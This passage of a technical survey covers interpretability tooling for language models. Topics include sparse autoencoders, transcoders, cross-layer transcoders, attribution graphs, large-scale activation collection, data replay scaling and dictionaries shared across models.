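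For Gemma 3, the team copied each base dictionary and continued training it on activations from conversations, with user prompts from two public collections and replies written by the Gemma models. McDougall and colleagues report that this speeds up training and makes the sparsity more stable. It also makes the base and chat dictionaries easy to compare, because each chat latent starts out as the base latent with the same number. But a latent can change during the extra training, so a description of the base latent needs checking before anyone applies it to the chat model. Because the dictionary does not grow, a feature that only the chat model has must take over an existing latent.

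### Transcoders and dictionaries that span layers

Much of the change from one layer's state to the next happens in the MLPs, where the effect of one latent on a later one depends on whatever else is active. A transcoder gets around this by standing in for the MLP. It takes the MLP's input **x** and predicts its output **y** from a few active latents:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{dec}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}} \rVert_2^2$$

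*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) reports that transcoders trained on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, so a single matrix can approximate it. A skip-transcoder adds this linear term, *W*_skip **x**, to its prediction, so its latents only have to cover the rest. In the Gemma 3 tests, this improved reconstruction at the same L0. The drawback is that the part of the computation the matrix handles has no latents to describe.

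The same feature often persists over many layers. Separate dictionaries for each layer then learn it repeatedly, and someone has to describe it each time. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several layers together. In Gemma Scope 2, each crosscoder covers the residual stream at four depths. Each latent reads from one of these four layers and helps reconstruct that layer and the later ones, so it cannot use later activations to reconstruct an earlier layer.

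A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) applies this idea to the MLPs. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

where **a**^ℓ′ lists the latents' values at layer ℓ′. Each pair of layers needs its own decoder matrix. For a model with 36 layers, that means 666 matrices instead of 36, and Google DeepMind trained CLTs only for its two smallest models.

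To reduce the work, the team built its multi-layer dictionaries from finished single-layer ones. Going through the layers in order, it copied the first latents of each dictionary, skipping any that closely resembled a latent from an earlier layer. Matryoshka training tends to make these first latents the most general. Further training then lowered L0 to the target. In one crosscoder that the team tracked, the latents' directions stayed fairly close to their starting points, which suggests that the single-layer dictionaries were already a good approximation.

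The new sparsity penalty may work less well for CLTs. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with a target of 360 active latents across all layers. The penalty weakens near the target, so L0 stopped falling at 452. This JumpReLU CLT left 32% of the variance unexplained, and 41% of its latents were dead. The group's method, which picks the 360 strongest latents from all layers together, left 27% unexplained, with 3% dead. However, the JumpReLU CLT did not start from finished single-layer dictionaries, so Google DeepMind's CLTs may be better than this comparison suggests.

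### Attribution graphs

CLTs are useful mainly for drawing attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps a model takes to produce one output token for one prompt. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced the method, which first replaces the model's MLPs with a CLT to form a "replacement model". For the prompt under study, it then adds the CLT's exact error back at every layer and fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The corrected model produces the original output, and its latents affect one another linearly.

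The graph's nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the candidate output tokens and the errors. An edge from latent *s* to latent *t* has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where *a*ₛ is the value of *s* and *w* is the weight of the connection on that prompt. If *s* has a value of 2 and the weight is 0.3, *s* contributes 0.6 to *t*. The sum of all such contributions is the value of *t* before its threshold applies.

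One of Anthropic's examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed latents that promote each word's first letter in the right position, and these feed a latent that promotes "DAG". Even a short prompt can produce a full graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so the team also grouped similar latents by hand.

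CLTs make the graphs smaller by merging repeated steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders contained a path of seven Copenhagen latents, which the CLT collapsed into latents at the first layer. McDougall and colleagues generally found the same advantage on Gemma 3. In an acronym example with the 1B chat model, the CLT graph needed fewer latents than the transcoder graph to account for a given share of the influence on the output.

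### Errors that build up across layers

Without the corrections, the replacement model drifts away from the original because each CLT layer is trained on the original model's activations but receives activations that earlier layers have already distorted. Anthropic's largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents and only about 11.5% of the error of a trivial guess. Even so, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only half the test prompts, which excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image models. Performance stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced the last few layers, but fell when they replaced all of them.

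The corrections restore the output without explaining it, because an error node has no inputs and no description. Two scores measure the effect of these errors. Completeness is the average share of a node's direct input that comes from sources other than errors, weighted by the node's influence. The replacement score is the share of influence that reaches the output from the prompt without passing through an error. For the JumpReLU CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained, the averages over 100 prompts were 0.90 and 0.59. Compounding can explain a gap of this size. If a tenth of the input at each step comes from errors, only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the influence along a five-step path avoids them. Their own method raised the replacement score to 0.62. Errors can dominate on unusual text. When Anthropic's team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words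 were errors, and the team could not trace why the model refused.

A graph with few errors can still be unfaithful. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing latents and comparing the effects in the corrected replacement model with those in the original. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the differences grew over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but did slightly worse on the direction of the effects and much worse on their size.

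CLTs may also leave out steps that the model performs. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network by hand to compute "exactly one of *a* and *b*, and exactly one of *c* and *d*". The first layer checks the two pairs and the second combines the answers. A CLT reproduced every output, but none of its second-layer latents fired. Its first-layer latents worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The sparsity penalty encourages this, since a latent that is already active can contribute to later layers at almost no extra penalty.

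A reader of the post objected that the CLT's shortcut matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, which the experiment did not test. The evidence from real models is also indirect. In Gemma 2 2B, almost all the influence in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, whereas in graphs from Gemma Scope's separate transcoders it built up evenly with depth. This comparison can't show which graphs are right because nobody knows the true circuits. In Zhuo and colleagues' CLTs for Qwen3-8B, the middle layers had the most active latents, although the first few layers also had more than would be expected from their low error.

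Attribution graphs have another limitation that better reconstruction would not remove. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. In one of Anthropic's multiple-choice examples, the graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B" in the question but does not show how the model recognised the correct option.

### What the library saves and what it leaves to do

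Training a CLT takes much less compute for a small model than for a large one. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained one for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100 chips, using 300 million tokens. Zhuo and colleagues used 3.2 billion tokens for Qwen3-8B, which would take about 39 hours on 128 GPUs at their fastest reported speed. Gemma Scope 2 users can skip training and load a dictionary with a few lines of code provided on Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page. The free software *circuit-tracer* draws attribution graphs from existing transcoders and lets users change latents to test them.

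Downloading trained dictionaries makes small projects possible. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), a single-author paper, used one downloaded SAE for the 4B chat model to look for latents that fired most strongly on each of four classes of sentences. The paper presents this as exploration because it used the same sentences to choose the latents and to display them. Confirming what those latents respond to would take new sentences and further tests.

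Users also have to choose among the many versions. For steering and similar work, the Gemma Scope 2 team recommends dictionaries with 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60. For attribution graphs, it suggests considering 16,000 latents, because wide dictionaries can require a great deal of computation on large models. Wide dictionaries also have more latents to check. The *Falsehood and Impossibility* study used the narrowest width, as did the main experiments in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which tests whether automatic descriptions of latents hold across languages, scripts and rewordings.

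The library is also useful only for Gemma 3. Google DeepMind released the dictionaries but not the 110 petabytes of activation data used to train them, so anyone who wants to train a dictionary on different text, or for a different model, must first collect new activations.

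## Cheaper activations and shared dictionaries: Kimi K2, replay and SharedSAE

A team that studies a model outside the published libraries has to carry out all five stages itself, from running the model to checking the descriptions. Three projects from 2026 try to reduce this work by collecting activations faster, training on the same activations many times, and sharing one dictionary across several models.

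### Collecting 3 billion activations in six hours

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, a February 2026 post, describes how the interpretability company collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open reasoning model with a trillion parameters. The company ran 3 billion tokens of text through the model and saved the residual stream after one layer. Kimi K3, a larger open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026).

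The simplest way to collect activations is to attach a hook, a piece of code that copies the activations each time the chosen layer runs. Goodfire treats 100 tokens per second as a typical speed for a naive setup. At that speed, processing 3 billion tokens would take about 347 days.

Inference servers, the programs companies use to answer many users at once with the same model, are much faster. To keep the GPUs busy, they merge tokens from many requests into one batch, split long texts into chunks, and spread the model's calculations over several GPUs. Goodfire modified SGLang, a free inference server, to save activations as it runs.

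An inference server first processes the prompt, a phase called prefill, and then generates the answer, a phase called decode. Prefill can handle many tokens in parallel because the whole prompt is already known. Decode is much slower per token because it produces one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it. Training an SAE requires activations but no new text, so prefill is enough. To study the model's own reasoning, a team can generate answers beforehand and feed them back in as prompts. This yields the same activations as generation would, apart from rounding, because a token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones. Skipping decode also let Goodfire do without CUDA graphs, which are prerecorded sequences of GPU instructions that mainly speed up decode and make it hard to add steps such as saving an activation.

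The remaining difficulty is getting the activations out. A GPU computes much faster than it can send data to main memory, and disks are slower still. If the model had to wait for each transfer, the server would lose much of its speed. Goodfire avoids the wait in four steps:

1. The GPU copies the activations into a staging buffer, an area of its own memory that the program reserved in advance. This copy is fast, and the model can carry on with the next layer.
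2. The program adds a small record to a queue called a ring buffer. The record contains the location of the copy, the texts its tokens came from, and a signal that shows when the copy is complete.
3. A separate thread on the CPU waits for the signal and then moves the data to pinned memory. The operating system keeps this part of main memory in a fixed place, so the GPU can transfer data to it quickly in the background.
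4. Another thread compresses the activations and writes them to disk.

To run efficiently, the server may batch tokens from many unrelated texts and split a long document into several pieces. The last thread therefore also separates the texts and works out each token's original position, so that an analyst can later look up which words produced an activation. Goodfire saved the residual stream just after the MLP's output is added. By then, the eight GPUs that share the model's calculations have already combined their partial results, so they didn't need to be combined afterwards.

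While collecting activations, one node of eight GPUs processes 14,000 tokens per second. Ten nodes process 140,000, so 3 billion tokens take just under six hours, or about 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach would take closer to a week on the same hardware, which would make its pipeline roughly 28 times as fast. The six hours do not include generating any answers beforehand.

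The compressed activations take up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. Google DeepMind's storage for Gemma 2 9B works out to about 14 kilobytes per token, even though Kimi K2 has more than 100 times as many parameters. The size of an activation depends on the residual stream's width and the precision of the stored numbers, not on the number of parameters. A larger model therefore needs much more compute to run, but not necessarily much more storage for its activations.

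Other teams may not have to build such a pipeline themselves. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, a free tool with a similar design. It slowed models down by 0.4% to 6.8% when they processed text in bulk, and by about 6% on average under moderate live traffic. These figures apply as long as the connection between the GPU and main memory can keep up; when it can't, the tool either makes the model wait or drops some of the data. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes IBM's open-source plug-in for recording and changing internal states in another inference server, vLLM.

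Goodfire's Kimi K2 post is good evidence that a company can collect activations at this scale, but the quality of the resulting dictionary is harder to judge. Goodfire trained an SAE on the activations and shows examples of steering, including changes to the model's reasoning while it works on a coding task. The post doesn't report the SAE's width, L0, explained variance or loss increase, and it includes no systematic test of the latents. For an earlier project on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, described in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), Goodfire released its two SAEs and the texts that activate each latent most strongly, so outsiders could examine them.

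### Training on the same activations many times

Even with faster collection, the activations take up tens of terabytes. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) examines whether an SAE needs all of that data. It distinguishes the total number of activations an SAE processes during training from the number of unique ones. An SAE that goes through 20 million stored activations 64 times processes 1.28 billion in total, but only 20 million are unique. This reuse is called replay.

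Most of their experiments use the residual stream at layer 15 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs use BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes only the average number of active latents per token, here at 32. The group tried four widths from 16,000 to 128,000 latents and three training budgets of 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activations. For each combination, they trained eight SAEs with different numbers of unique activations, from 1/128 of the budget up to all of it, for a total of 96 runs. Each set of eight has the same width and amount of training, so any difference in quality within a set comes from the number of unique activations.

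Very small stocks of activations gave clearly worse dictionaries. With a budget of 128 million and a width of 16,000, explained variance was 0.580 with 1 million unique activations and 0.639 with 128 million. But in every series, quality rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Koriagin and colleagues recommend the smallest stock whose explained variance is within 0.005 of the best in its series. For the largest budget, this gives the following results:

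| Width | Best explained variance | Recommended unique activations | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20 million | 64 |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40 million | 32 |
| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80 million | 16 |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160 million | 8 |

Replay also divides the storage needed by the number of passes. A Llama activation takes up 8 kibibytes, so all 1.28 billion would need 9.54 tebibytes. The 20 million activations in the top row need only 152.6 gibibytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop's disk. Across all widths and budgets, replay reduces storage by a factor of 8 to 64.

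To predict the effect of replay in other cases, the group converts repeated data into an equivalent amount of fresh data. If *U* is the number of unique activations and *N* the training budget, each activation is repeated *R* = *N*/*U* − 1 times after its first use. The effective number of activations is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

Here *R*\* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. The first few repetitions are worth almost as much as fresh data, while later ones add less and less. However often the SAE repeats the data, *N*_eff cannot exceed *U*(1 + *R*\*). Explained variance (EV) then depends on the width *D* and the effective number of activations:

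$$\mathrm{EV} = 0.760 - 0.328\,D^{-0.486} - 0.440\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}, \qquad R^* = 103.3\,D^{-0.526}$$

The constants apply when *D* is in thousands and *N*_eff is in millions. The *D* term is the loss from having too few latents, and the *N*_eff term is the loss from having too little varied data.

For the top row of the table, *R* is 63 and *R*\* is about 24, so the effective number of activations is 20 million × [1 + 24 × (1 − e^(−63/24))]. This means that 64 passes over 20 million activations, or 1.28 billion in total, are worth about as much as 465 million fresh ones. The formula still predicts an explained variance of 0.651, compared with 0.660 for fresh data. The difference is small because a dictionary this narrow is limited more by its width than by its data. The width term subtracts 0.085 from the explained variance, while the data term subtracts 0.023 with replay and 0.015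 without.

In the same example, the formula predicts 0.660 for fresh data, higher than the best measured value of 0.653. The predicted gap of 0.009 exceeds the 0.005 limit, so a team relying on the formula would store 40 million activations instead of 20 million. Across the twelve combinations of width and budget, using the formula instead of the measurements leads to a stock one step larger in six cases and the same stock in the other six.

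Replay also reduces the amount of text the language model has to process, but the total saving in computation depends on how much of it goes into generating activations. Suppose that generating an activation takes ten times as much computation as training the SAE on it once. With 64 passes, the total falls by a factor of about 9.5 compared with generating every activation fresh. If the two steps take the same amount, it falls by a factor of only about 2, because the SAE still needs the full 1.28 billion training examples. These ratios follow from a formula in the paper, and Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

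### How far the replay results carry over

Quality also levelled off in the other settings the group tried, all with 32,000 latents. These included an early and a late layer of Llama, three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries. With a budget of 640 million activations, Python code needed 40 million unique ones, the same as web text, while mathematical text needed 80 million.

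The savings from replay seem to shrink as dictionaries get wider. Each row in the table above works out to about 1,250 unique activations per latent. If that ratio held for OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4, the dictionary would need about 20 billion unique activations. OpenAI trained it on 40 billion tokens, so replay would have saved only about half the storage. This is a rough guess, since the dictionary is more than 100 times as wide as any in the replay study and GPT-4 is a very different model.

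The savings also depend on how much quality loss is acceptable. Halving the limit to 0.0025, with a budget of 640 million, reduces the saving for the widest dictionary from 8 times to 4 times. Each result comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how much of such a small difference is due to chance.

Koriagin and colleagues also scored dictionaries with up to 64,000 latents on measures other than explained variance. Scores for automatic descriptions stayed high throughout, but two of the three widths needed 160 million unique activations to approach their best score, two to four times the number estimated from explained variance. Absorption did not fall steadily with more varied data, and it rose at widths of 32,000 and 64,000. Replay therefore doesn't seem to make absorption worse, but a team cannot use explained variance to predict absorption.

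These tests mostly reflect features that occur fairly often, so they could miss damage to rare ones. An SAE trained with replay cannot learn a feature that never appears in the stored data. If a feature occurs on a fraction *p* of tokens and the tokens are independent, the chance that it is missing from *U* activations is (1 − *p*)^*U*. For a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens, this chance is about 82% with 20 million activations, but practically zero with 1.28 billion. A dictionary with 16,000 latents would be unlikely to learn such a rare feature anyway. But if a dictionary is meant to cover rare concepts, its average explained variance could look fine even when many of those concepts are missing from the training data.

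### One dictionary for several models

Replay reduces the compute needed to train a dictionary, but every new dictionary still needs its own descriptions, even when two models represent much the same things, because separately trained SAEs divide up the features differently. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained separate SAEs for four language models and paired each latent with the latent in another model's dictionary whose activations were most similar. The median correlation was only 0.43, and it reached 0.77 for two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points.

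An alternative is to train one dictionary for all the models from the start. Crosscoders can span several models as well as several layers. Two later methods, Universal Sparse Autoencoders (USAE) and SPARC, came from research on image models. Each USAE training step picks one model at random, encodes its activation, and reconstructs the activations of all the models from the result. SPARC adds up each latent's values across the models and keeps the latents with the largest totals, so that every model uses the same latents. This works less well when only one model is running, because there are no values from other models to add.

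SharedSAE builds on SPARC's approach. Ognev and colleagues used four small base models from different developers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Their shared dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active at a time. Each model has its own encoder and decoder because the models' activations differ in length and scale. Any given latent, such as latent 500, is still meant to represent the same thing in all four models.

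The models also split text into tokens differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The program therefore goes through the text with all four models in parallel, finds the shortest stretches that end at a token boundary in every model, and takes each model's activation at the last token of each stretch. In 93% of cases, the stretch is a single token in every model.

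Next, the method has to choose latents that suit all four models. Simply adding up their values would not work, because typical activation sizes differ by a factor of up to about a thousand. In an early test without any correction, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total. SharedSAE therefore scales each model's list of latent values **a**ₘ to length 1 before adding them:

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}_k\left(\sum_{m} \frac{\mathbf{a}_m}{\lVert \mathbf{a}_m \rVert}\right)$$

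where *I* is the set of latents that may be active. Suppose there are two models and three latents, and only one latent may be active. The values are (4, 3, 0) in the smaller-scale model and (0, 300, 400) in the other. Adding them directly gives (4, 303, 400) and selects the third latent, which the smaller-scale model does not use at all. After scaling, the lists are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (0.8, 1.2, 0.8), which selects the second latent, the only one present in both. The models then keep their original values for it, 3 and 300.

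In half of the training steps, the values of a single, randomly chosen model determine which latents are active, which prepares the shared dictionary for use with one model alone. In an early test, this raised explained variance for Gemma on its own from 0.155 to 0.727. The training loss also includes the error from reconstructing each model's activation from every other model's latent values, which pushes each latent to represent the same thing in every model.

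### What sharing costs in quality

Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE with the earlier methods and four dedicated SAEs, one for each model. All had the same number of latents and were trained on the same text. They tested SharedSAE and SPARC using only one model to select the latents, as in normal use.

| Dictionary | Explained variance, average | Explained variance, Gemma 3 | KL divergence, average |
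|---|---|---|---|
| Four dedicated SAEs | 0.831 | 0.868 | 0.274 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.821 | 0.330 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.787 | 0.515 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.233 | 0.869 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.251 | 1.534 |

KL divergence measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the reconstruction replaces the activation, with 0 meaning no change. SharedSAE keeps 96.6% of the dedicated SAEs' explained variance, but its KL divergence is 20% higher, and for Qwen3 it is 66% higher. The paper also emphasises the share of loss recovered, which is 0.957 for SharedSAE and 0.963 for the dedicated SAEs. As with OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4, this measure makes the difference look smaller than it is.

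SharedSAE is better than all three earlier methods. The averages exaggerate its lead over the crosscoder and SPARC, because both do very badly on Gemma, whose activations are on a different scale from the other models'. On the other three models, SharedSAE averages 0.798 and SPARC 0.734. Ognev and colleagues also had to adapt USAE and SPARC to language models themselves, and the original developers might have got better results.

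Latents in the shared dictionary correspond much better across models than latents in separate dictionaries. When latents are selected separately for each model, the median correlation between a latent's activations in two models is 0.785, compared with 0.43 for matched latents from separate SAEs. On a typical token, all four models share 59 of their 128 active latents. Training directly encourages this agreement, so the agreement alone doesn't show that a latent means the same thing in each model.

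To test meaning, the team had a language model describe a sample of 100 latents, then scored the descriptions in each model. When a description was clear in at least one model, it usually worked in the others too, with an average clarity score of 0.85 out of 1. But only about 17% of latents had a description that was clear in at least one model, or 30% when the team used the best of four separately written descriptions. The dedicated SAEs had similarly few clear descriptions. In another test, the team described 90 latents separately from each model's texts, and the four descriptions named the same concept for 88 of them. This result is less representative, because the team had picked latents that all the models used and that correlated well.

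A latent can have the same meaning in two models but different effects. When the team steered with 12 shared latents at their normal strength, the share of generated texts containing the intended concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. Steering generally worked with latents for broad topics, such as geological layers, but never with latents for specific tokens, such as month names. In other tests, a latent's effects on the output were only moderately similar across the models. Researchers can therefore reuse a description as a first guess at what a latent detects, but they have to test the latent's effects separately in each model.

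### Adding a new model

Shared descriptions would save more work if they also applied to models released later. To add a model, Ognev and colleagues freeze everything in SharedSAE and train only a new encoder and decoder, so the existing latents and descriptions don't change. They run the new model on the same text as the original four, whose activations determine which latents should be active. In half of the steps, the latents are selected from the new model's activations alone, so that it can later work without the others.

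The group tested this by training SharedSAE on three of the models and adding the fourth afterwards. On average, the added model reached 98% of the explained variance of its dedicated SAE. Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different kind of attention in three out of four layers, reached 97%. For this model, leaving out the steps in which its activations alone determined the latents lowered its explained variance in solo use from 0.78 to 0.35. The chat version of Llama-3.2-1B and Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B did about as well with SharedSAE as with dedicated SAEs.

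Adding a model to SharedSAE took 45 to 67 minutes on one GPU, but this doesn't save training compared with a dedicated SAE. SharedSAE for four models has 478 million parameters, the same as four dedicated SAEs, and each new model adds about as many as a dedicated SAE would. The advantage is that the shared latents already have descriptions. But a frozen dictionary has no free latents for features that only the new model has. Those features end up in the reconstruction error or in latents described as something else, which makes it harder to tell what is new about the model.

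Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that USAE and SPARC align only the numbering of latents, while the directions remain specific to each model. The same is true of SharedSAE, because it has separate decoders. Zhu and Luo's own method, tested on image models, converts all activations to a common length and gives the models one shared set of directions, plus a private set for each. The shared set alone reached an average explained variance of 0.54, and both sets together reached 0.60. A description can be reused even if the directions are separate, since it only has to fit the texts on which a latent fires. Separate directions matter more for someone who wants to use a direction from one model in another.

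*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses small adapters to translate each language model's activations into a common space, where a single TopK SAE with 32,768 latents works for all the models. For the same text, two models typically share about 24 of their 32 active latents. This was also true of OLMo, which was added only after the SAE was trained. The result suggests that designs other than SharedSAE's can also reuse latents in a new model.

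### Savings at each stage

The three projects reduce different parts of the work:

| Stage | Goodfire's pipeline | Replay | SharedSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | about 28 times faster | 8 to 64 times fewer tokens | no saving |
| Storing activations | no saving | 8 to 64 times less | no saving |
| Training the dictionary | no saving | no saving | no saving |
| Describing latents | no saving | no saving | one description for several models |
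| Checking descriptions | no saving | no saving | still needed for each model |

Nobody has tested these methods together, so it would be wrong to multiply their savings. SharedSAE, for example, already relies heavily on replay, with up to 62 passes over only 3.9 million text positions. That is about 120 unique activations per latent, a tenth of the 1,250 that the replay study recommends for Llama 3.1 8B. SharedSAE's storage probably can't be cut further, and more varied data might improve both it and the dedicated SAEs, by different amounts. For Kimi K2, at 1,250 activations per latent, 3 billion activations would be enough for a dictionary of 2.4 million latents. Whether Goodfire could have collected fewer depends on the width of its SAE, which the company has not reported, and on whether a result from an 8-billion-parameter model applies to one with a trillion.

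## Tests of whether larger dictionaries find real structure

The methods described so far can produce millions of latents, but a latent with good scores may still reflect the training method more than the model. Researchers who rely on latents make one or more of three claims about them. The first is that latents are useful, for example for finding texts on a topic or for steering, and the second is that they are reproducible, so that a second training run on the same activations would find them again. The third and most ambitious is that they are the model's own units, the parts its later layers use. None of these claims implies the others. For example, a list of random directions is perfectly reproducible if everyone uses the same list, but it reveals nothing about the model.

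### Artificial data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers cannot check a dictionary against them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore began with artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data, and measured the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest latent.

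When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained roughly 70% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK found 99.9% of the features. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

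Interference between features makes this test hard. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features can make an absent one appear active with a strength of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45. The same estimate is 0.26 for 160 active latents in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. But TopK's success with equally common features shows that the directions were recoverable. The other designs missed them, and this could not be detected from their explained variance.

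Recovery also depends on how the activations are scaled before training. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) shows this for the matrix that converts a model's last activation into output scores. If this matrix amplifies one direction 100 times as much as another, training an SAE on the output scores gives errors in that direction 10,000 times as much weight. On artificial data whose features existed before the amplification, undoing it raised the average match between latents and features from 0.506 to 0.913. In another experiment, the features existed only after the amplification, and undoing it lowered the match from 0.84 to 0.48. Researchers don't know which case applies to a real model, so they can't tell in advance whether undoing the amplification will improve recovery.

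### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions in which training could not freely change one part:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent keeps a random direction, and only the encoder and biases learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting point.
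- In the frozen encoder, the pattern each latent looks for is random, and only its threshold and its direction in the decoder learn.

If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has learned the model's features, these versions should score much worse. The team trained them on 500 million tokens, mainly using activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160.

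| Dictionary | Explained variance | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Concept detection measures how accurately the single best latent recognises a concept, such as a language or a profession. Guessing would score 0.5. In causal editing, the team replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for which language Parisians speak as French. The team also had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 latents from each dictionary and use the descriptions to predict which texts activate them. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with the soft-frozen decoder.

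Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their conclusion that the random baselines match fully trained SAEs, because they take the best baseline for each score and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across two designs and three layers, the fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at concept detection in 21 and at causal editing in 20. Some of the remaining differences may also be real but too small to detect with only three training runs per version.

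The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. The encoder determines which texts a latent fires on, so training can still produce easily described latents when the decoder is frozen. In the soft-frozen decoder, a direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When the team raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which allows a similarity of 0.31 with a perpendicular feature, explained variance fell to 0.691, but concept detection stayed at 0.637 and causal editing at 0.681.

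The frozen encoder is the better test of whether descriptions depend on learning, because what its latents respond to is random. Only about 30% of its latents had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7. Training therefore partly explains why trained latents are easy to describe, although a random encoder can also produce some latents that look meaningful. Heap and colleagues, cited by Korznikov and colleagues, found apparent features even in untrained transformers.

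The causal editing score seems to be the least informative. It averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so a dictionary whose edits do nothing would get about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one version with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and detected concepts no better than chance, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

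The experiment shows that good scores are weak evidence that latents are the model's own units. The latents may still be useful, since even a random direction with a well-trained encoder can detect a topic. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design, which would quadruple the number of training runs.

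### Training again from a different random start

An SAE's weights start as random numbers generated from a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds on an MLP in the small model Pythia 160M. Both SAEs had about 32,000 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Because the order of latents is arbitrary, the researchers matched latents across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it separately on encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

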